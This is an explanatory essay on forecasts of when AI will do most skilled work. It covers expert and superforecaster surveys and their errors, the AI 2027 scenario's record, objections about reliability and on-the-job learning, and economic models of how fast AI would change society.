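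But definitions don't explain everything, because the panel also expects slower progress on METR's benchmark than recent trends imply. When the survey began, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, but didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Each doubling after 2026 would therefore take around three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and members of the public in 2037. METR's figure for May was just over three hours. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours by early 2027.

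Small changes in a survey question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. In the latest survey, the median was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to justify. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought the questions through. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

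Analysing the survey answers adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, AI Impacts' series puts the median forecast from the 2016 survey at 2061, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares that survey with a later one, puts it at 2058. A three-year difference hardly matters for a date around 2060, but it would for one near 2030.

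Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses in 2024, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Staff at the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress, and the survey probably under-represents them because their companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Anthropic's employees and the US public, 91% of the employees and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

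Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The AI Futures forecasts include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

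*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the first results from the Institute's panel in 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. The 23% figure was widely quoted, but it turned out not to mean what it seemed to.

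The panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why the difference matters.

An example adapted from titotal's shows how much an expert's estimate of the share of the panel choosing "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If another expert had the same expectations of the panel but estimated the share at 23%, she would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

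At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and giving his own probability. Others may have done the same, but nobody can tell how many, so the 23% can't be converted into a chance of rapid progress.

The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended this type of question by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. It also pointed out that none of its main findings depended on this question alone. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking people directly what they believe.

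Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and panelists had no option for less progress than that. An expert who expected very little from AI would still have had to call that outcome "slow progress", so the 28% may combine very different views.

The newer AGI forecast has a milder form of the same problem. Panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the median of 2050 includes any delay they expect between AGI arriving and their colleagues accepting that it has.

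### Early predictions of a date near 2030

Some people named dates near 2030 long before today's AI existed. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has kept to that date. Both based their forecasts largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

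Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions may prove accurate, but they are well known partly because they haven't yet been proven wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Picking out only the old predictions that match today's forecasts overlooks failures like his. Vinge and Kurzweil also didn't know about the limits on chips and spending that now make the years around 2030 look important, so their dates don't support the argument based on those limits.

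### Surveys of researchers

The AI Impacts median moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave 2060. Of the 19 years by which the AI Impacts date moved, 12 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as researchers took in the success of ChatGPT. Because so much of the change came between two surveys, it means little that the expected wait, which fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, would reach zero in about 2030 if it kept falling at the same rate.

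Researchers' dates haven't always moved earlier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in 2016) describes an older survey in which respondents put even odds at around 2040 to 2050. That is close to the latest AI Impacts result, although the two surveys questioned different groups.

Researchers have a mixed record on narrower milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones about seven years later and judged them "just right" overall. But in 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, and 80,000 Hours thinks models could arguably do so by 2023 and definitely by 2024.

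Forecasters made a larger error on mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checking the proof could take years, but AI had also solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October. Todd had also underestimated progress, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

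### Superforecasters and benchmark forecasts

The clearest forecasting failures came from the Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. All experts together gave 3%, and the five AI specialists who answered gave 9%. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT.

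It is too early to judge the 1% forecast, but a related one has failed. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

Their answers on AGI were also inconsistent. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but when the Institute asked them directly about AGI soon afterwards, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions differed, but Hadshar concludes that people gave later dates when asked directly. The 1% might also have changed with a different question, so it may not be a considered estimate.

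Forecasts from the newer panel have also proved inaccurate. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the score came from solving five.

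Todd, who sits on the panel, expected more progress than most of its members but still underestimated it. AI passed his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, with a score of 40%, and had nearly reached his 2030 figure by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. He set many of his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent on a logarithmic scale is a rise from 10% to 20%.

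Other forecasters did better, and not all of them underestimated benchmark progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking.

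The forecasters in that exercise had a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who expected AGI early were therefore good at predicting benchmarks one year ahead. That counts in their favour, but people can forecast benchmarks without having any view on whether high scores lead to AGI.

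Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been both too low and too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of the year, which may have been too optimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

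### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. Their April 2026 estimate was about 65%. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace continues at 75%, or in early 2028 if it continues at 60%.

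Individual predictions varied widely around the average pace. The scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. But the scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects, which has not happened, and its authors doubt that the leading companies are as secure against attack as predicted. They call their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because a survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise.

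AI is also much further behind the scenario in speeding up AI research than on the other measures. The AI Futures Project says this is partly because it overestimated the speed-up at the scenario's start. This gap matters more than a miss on revenue because the scenario's later events depend on AI accelerating research. The project graded its own work, and a different choice of measures could raise or lower the result.

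The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never the whole team's central estimate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. If none appears in 2027, that will count against Kokotajlo's early view much more than against Lifland's.

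### Forecasts that moved later

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus was 50 years away. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 2031, but a year later it had moved out to 2033, and the date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance had also moved two years later. Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 in late July 2026. The forecasts moved later during a year when AI beat many benchmark forecasts, possibly because the Metaculus test includes robotics, which has advanced more slowly. The test omits long projects and original scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

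Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both later and earlier. His median was around 2027 when he began work on *AI 2027* and late 2029 at the start of 2026. He then moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Over the same eight months, Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's updates. Both explained their reasons each time, and changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice. But a planner can't rely on a median that moves by two years within eight months to decide whether to expect an automated coder in 2027 or 2029.

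### What past errors imply about 2030

How much a missed forecast should change the estimated chance of AGI depends on how closely the forecast event is connected to AGI. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that AI was advancing fast. If it was, the forecaster expected a 15% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 and an 8% chance of AGI by 2030. If it wasn't, the forecaster put those chances at 0.9% and 0.2%. Overall, this forecaster would have given olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and AGI a 1% chance, as the superforecasters did.

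After AI reached the gold-medal score, the forecaster should have raised the probability of the fast view from 10% to 65%, and the probability of AGI by 2030 from 1% to about 5%, which is still low. Someone who thought mathematical skill had nothing to do with AGI would have stayed at 1%.

More surprises of the same kind would raise the figure further, but not in proportion to their number, because they can share a cause. Scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the olympiad all rose after developers learned to train models to reason, so a forecaster who failed to foresee that one advance would have missed all three. Those misses are not independent evidence that the forecaster is too cautious about everything else. The record also mostly covers tasks that software can check, with few results on the long, poorly defined work that AGI must also do.

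The automated-coder forecasts will be easier to judge, because the forecasters disagree so much about the next few years. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that no automated coder would exist by April 2030, and Lifland gave almost 50%. If none exists by then, the result would favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by nearly five to one, provided that AI companies had moved as fast as they could. A long pause in training would break that condition and make the forecasts much harder to score.

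## What could keep AI from doing most skilled work by 2030?

AI already does many short pieces of skilled work acceptably, but it rarely completes a whole project to a client's standard. Sceptics give four main reasons: mistakes pile up over long tasks, developers can't easily train models on work that software can't check, models don't learn on the job, and some skills need data that only years of real use can supply. All four weaknesses exist today, but people disagree about whether they will last until 2030.

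### Single tasks and whole projects

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the broadest test of AI on ordinary work. It uses more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations and over 17,000 ratings from people who do those jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most such tasks, but only at "minimally sufficient" quality, which is less than many clients would want.

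*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by giving agents hundreds of real freelance projects in fields such as software, design, architecture and data analysis, many of which take people many hours. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept the finished work, so partial work gets no credit. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects at over 95%.

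The two results can both be true. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, AI does each one acceptably 70% of the time, and the project fails if any task is done badly. AI would then complete 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of such projects. At the success rates that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030, it would complete between 28% and 74%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, and many involve drawings and other files that a text-based test leaves out. Still, the share of projects AI completes can stay near zero for years while it gets better at individual tasks, and then rise quickly.

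OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic job tasks, and 80,000 Hours sees rapid progress on it. Epoch AI, in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), calls the approach fundamentally flawed for predicting when AI will be able to do people's jobs, despite the care that hundreds of experts put into the tasks. Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee. That trial is closer to what an employer would want to know. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, looks at trials in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that AI still struggles to run a business.

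### Errors that add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. So success on the 20-step task described earlier rises from 12% to 82% when reliability per step goes from 90% to 99%. A month-long project might take a thousand steps. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would finish about one in 23,000 such projects, while one that is 99.99% reliable would finish 90% of them.

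Gary Marcus has long criticised language models as unreliable. His forecast that AGI won't arrive this decade can't be judged yet. But his criticism still has merit, because OpenAI's models need help with about one in seven research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

Reliability can also improve abruptly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and reversed his view. The best explanation Wiblin knows of is that more data and computing power had made each step reliable enough for programmers to delegate whole tasks.

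Agents can recover from mistakes, too. If an agent goes wrong on 10% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, its effective reliability is 99% per step. Agents can also try a task repeatedly. An agent with a 12% chance of finishing a task has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, though someone still has to identify which attempt worked.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability. More attempts won't help with such tasks, where the model probably lacks some skill it needs.

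### Work without a quick check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but much skilled work can't be scored quickly. A company may wait years to find out whether its strategy was sound. Wiblin reports that METR and many others think the amount of feedback a task provides is the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest.

One forecast shows how wide the resulting gap could be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

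AI may improve slowly even at tasks whose results are easy to check. Software can easily confirm that an agent ordered the right item online, but AI has improved more slowly at using a computer than at coding. Dwarkesh Patel attributes this partly to computer use being harder to practise (*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). A developer can have a thousand agents attempt the same new feature on identical copies of a program, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build replicas of common websites and applications, but for now that takes a great deal of labour.

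Progress in video games fits this explanation, because a developer can restart a game as often as it likes. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was terrible at Pokémon. The newer Claude Fable 5 has finished Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, which 80,000 Hours considers about human level.

The best reply is that judging work is easier than producing it, so one model can grade another's attempts even where no exact answer exists. Skills also carry over between fields. OpenAI's o1, for example, improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. In March 2026 The New York Times found that most people preferred AI writing to that of authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin, but a reader's preference is itself a quick check. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, finds that efforts to extend reinforcement learning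 beyond easily checked tasks have not produced huge gains, and that even in software engineering models often show worse judgement than an intern. The evidence suggests that AI will keep improving at work that is hard to check, but more slowly.

### Learning on the job

Developers freeze a model's parameters before they release it, so its work doesn't change them. Agents instead keep notes in text files, which software feeds back to them in later sessions. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He still hired people for simple editing jobs because, unlike the models, they learned his preferences.

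Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thought it might take another five to ten years before models could learn on the job as well as people do. The essay shows why this matters with the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would pay for a separate training run for every such task.

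Models might be able to learn from experience without changing their parameters. If they could take in enough text at once, they might read a record of six months' work at a company before each task. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Patel's first essay, argued that models differ from people in degree. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from it, but they are improving at both.

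Researchers also have early methods for updating a model after training. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a 2025 MIT paper in which a small model wrote its own training notes and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. Feedback at work is often less clear than the answer to a puzzle, though.

Patel has since changed his forecast but not his view of today's models. In December 2025 he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. By November 2026 he expected AI to automate AI research within a couple of years and to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to him in June 2025, that learning on the job would come soon after AI took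 over the research. Yet Patel still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is worse than people at almost everything and can't do his video editor's job. His forecast for 2030 therefore depends on AI automating its own research, which remains uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that he was too cautious earlier. Agents became useful for substantial coding projects without any apparent progress in learning on the job. He also expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in July 2026. Neither result shows that an agent can do an entire job without learning as it goes.

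### Skills that need real-world data

Some knowledge may come only from doing the work. 80,000 Hours lists this among the ways AI progress could disappoint, because AI might need years of data from real workplaces, which companies can collect only after they deploy AI widely.

The problem is worse because models learn inefficiently. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. Training a model in each skill also takes hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides. Simulated practice may not make up for this inefficiency. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so agents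 have to keep learning from experience.

A similar argument has already failed once. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within months GPT-3.5 got it right fairly consistently, and GPT-4 did so easily. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun's broader claim that enlarging language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. That remains open, partly because developers keep adding new training methods. Despite his doubts about the method, LeCun now expects AGI in "several years", according to 80,000 Hours.

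Ege Erdil makes the fullest case for a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work and gave a 30% chance that it would take ten or less. He argues that progress needs real-world data and computing power as well as research, and that the economy can't supply enough data and computing power until AI has automated much of it.

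Erdil also expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it takes on work that evolution equipped people to do well, an idea known as Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but AI agents are less than ten times faster at research tasks. He therefore thinks AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. As a rough marker, he uses the point at which the world's AI chips match the combined computing power of all human brains.

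The world may reach that marker sooner than his 20 years. Erdil puts a brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100 chip, so matching everyone alive would take about 8 billion H100 equivalents. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If that number triples each year through 2029 and its growth then slows gradually, as in the earlier example, it would pass 8 billion in 2032. But nobody knows the brain's speed to within a factor of ten, and many of those chips would be training models instead of doing people's jobs.

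AI revenue has so far grown faster than Erdil expected. He thought growth would slow, but frontier AI revenue grew 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026, up from threefold in 2024. He also saw no reason for revenue per chip to rise much before AI had automated the economy. But world computing capacity is only tripling each year, so revenue per chip has been rising roughly 80% a year in 2026.

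Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. *AI Timelines*, an older comparison of his views with Cotra's and Kokotajlo's, gives his median as 40 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he now puts full automation at 2040 and sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

### What to look for by 2028

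| Objection | Results by the end of 2028 that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors add up | Agents still fail more than 90% of freelance projects | Clients would accept most of the projects that agents complete |
| Much work has no quick check | AI keeps improving at coding and mathematics but stalls at office work and open-ended research | Experienced staff accept AI's work on vague assignments about as often as a colleague's |
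| Models don't learn on the job | After six months at a company, an agent does no better than a fresh copy | An agent improves over those months as much as a new employee |
| Skills need real-world data | Each new occupation still takes a large collection of expert examples | Models learn unfamiliar software about as fast as people, without special training data |

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at both would weaken the objection that AI needs real-world data, though Erdil predicts this success and still expects full automation in 2040.

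In 2025, Patel offered a bet that covers more of the objections at once. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, and fill in and submit the form. The task is long and untidy, and one wrong figure can spoil the result. If AI still can't do it at the end of 2028, it is unlikely to be doing most skilled work two years later.

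## How quickly would society change once the capability existed?

Estimates range from about ten years to several decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, as electricity's did. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

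Growth rates show how far apart these accounts are. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in 23 years, while one that grows 30% a year doubles in just over two and a half. No large economy has sustained growth close to 30%, which economists call explosive.

### The normal-technology view

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers improve what models can do, companies build products with the models, people learn to use the products, and organisations and sometimes laws change to suit. For a law firm, developing a model that can find precedents is only the first stage. Someone still has to connect it to the court records, lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and the firm may have to stop charging by the hour.

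Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it often needs many people to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of conference slides, Narayanan says AI will transform society "over decades."

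Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example partly weakens their case, since a simple product change removed a barrier that had lasted about a year.

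The comparison with electricity rests on *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Factory owners could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, owners at first simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same overhead shafts, and they gained almost nothing. The gains came when each machine had its own small motor, which let owners remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

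Steam took even longer to raise productivity. Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, cited in an IMF article (2025), found that the gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity much.

AI may well spread faster than electric motors did. Firms already have the computers and networks it needs, and a capable model could help redesign the work around it, which a motor couldn't do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, in regulation and institutions, so better models can't remove them. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That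 concession matters more now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, grows at least 25-fold. The 25-fold figure combines a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running a model of given ability with 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models. They think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades, and perhaps within years. After that, the growth of AI effort would largely determine how fast the total grows.

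They convert research effort into progress with a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because discoveries get harder as technology advances. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which is the normal pace in this model.

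A century of progress in a decade means ten times that pace for ten years. Research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start (10 to the power of 1/0.75), then grow 40% a year as discoveries became harder, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort grew at a steady rate without the initial jump, it would have to increase about 2,700-fold under the formula.

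Even their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in its own development, far exceeds this. Each year, algorithms still improve 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. Slower chip production wouldn't change the conclusion. If computing power grew only 1.56-fold a year, the rate implied by Todd's estimates for the years after 2029, research effort would still grow about 800,000-fold in a decade.

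The estimate is much more sensitive to the physical side of research. Chemists need laboratories, and drug trials have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 70% and physical work and equipment 30%, then raising the required growth in AI effort to 10,000-fold. But their formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

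Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, output can grow without limit even when only one input grows, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software development. If the same figure applied to thinking and physical work in research, with the same 70% and 30% weights, unlimited AI thinking would raise research effort by only about 50% and speed up progress by about a third. Achieving a century of progress in a decade would then also require at least 400 times as much laboratory equipment and physical work.

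The figure for software may be too low for science. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could run simulations, reuse old data and plan each experiment very carefully. They also point out that fields such as mathematics need little equipment, so average progress could be very fast even if medicine lagged. But a century's worth of progress concentrated in mathematics and computer science would leave hospitals and building sites much as they were.

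In a footnote to their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a different limit, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as much research effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that their case is no longer clear under that assumption.

### What 30% growth would require

In the models that Demirer and colleagues summarise, the limit on partly automated research also applies to the whole economy. If AI did half of all work instantly and at no cost, but every product still needed people to do the other half, output could at most double. A doubling spread over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, and one spread over thirty years would add a little over 2. In either case, the boost would end once output had doubled.

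*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a boost of this kind to the light bulb, which raised productivity until everyone had one. AI would have a longer-lasting effect if it kept prompting inventions, as the dynamo did, or improved research, as the microscope did.

For growth to stay near 30%, machines would have to replace people in nearly all work, including physical work, so that the economy could build its own workforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion and illustrate it with automated factories that can build copies of themselves in two years. Power plants and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. If three-quarters of the automated factories made more factories, their number would grow 75% every two years, which is 32% a year, or a doubling every two and a half years.

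Their calculation for robots gives an even faster rate. A $100,000 robot that replaced a worker on $50,000 a year and worked about five times the hours would do work worth $250,000 a year. After perhaps $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. The first robots would earn that return, but it would fall as more robots competed for the same work and lowered its price.

Robot production would also start from a very low base, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching a billion a year would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year and more than eight years at two. They also compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Robots are therefore very unlikely to transform physical work by 2030, even if AI can do most office work by then.

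People and institutions would cause further delays. The US drug regulator, for example, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to overcome slow permitting, because a country that waived its permitting rules could soon have most of the world's industry. But voters who live near the new factories may oppose such a waiver.

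### Adoption and profit in 2026

US firms are adopting AI steadily, but most don't use it yet. In a nationally representative survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks, 17% to 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Firms' expectations have been fairly accurate so far. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to use AI within six months, and actual use matched that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

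In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function. It had previously asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, so combining the older and newer figures overstates how fast adoption has grown. If the share of US firms using AI rose from 17% to 20% over five months and keeps rising linearly at that rate, a little over half will use it at the end of 2030.

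The share of firms also understates how many people work where AI is in use, because a corner shop counts as much as a supermarket chain and large firms adopt AI more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows, with Census data from the winter, that weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). None of these figures measures how much the work has changed, since a firm counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks.

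McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June about the scale of their organisations' AI use and the profit from it. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). That is far above the Census figure, partly because 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes.

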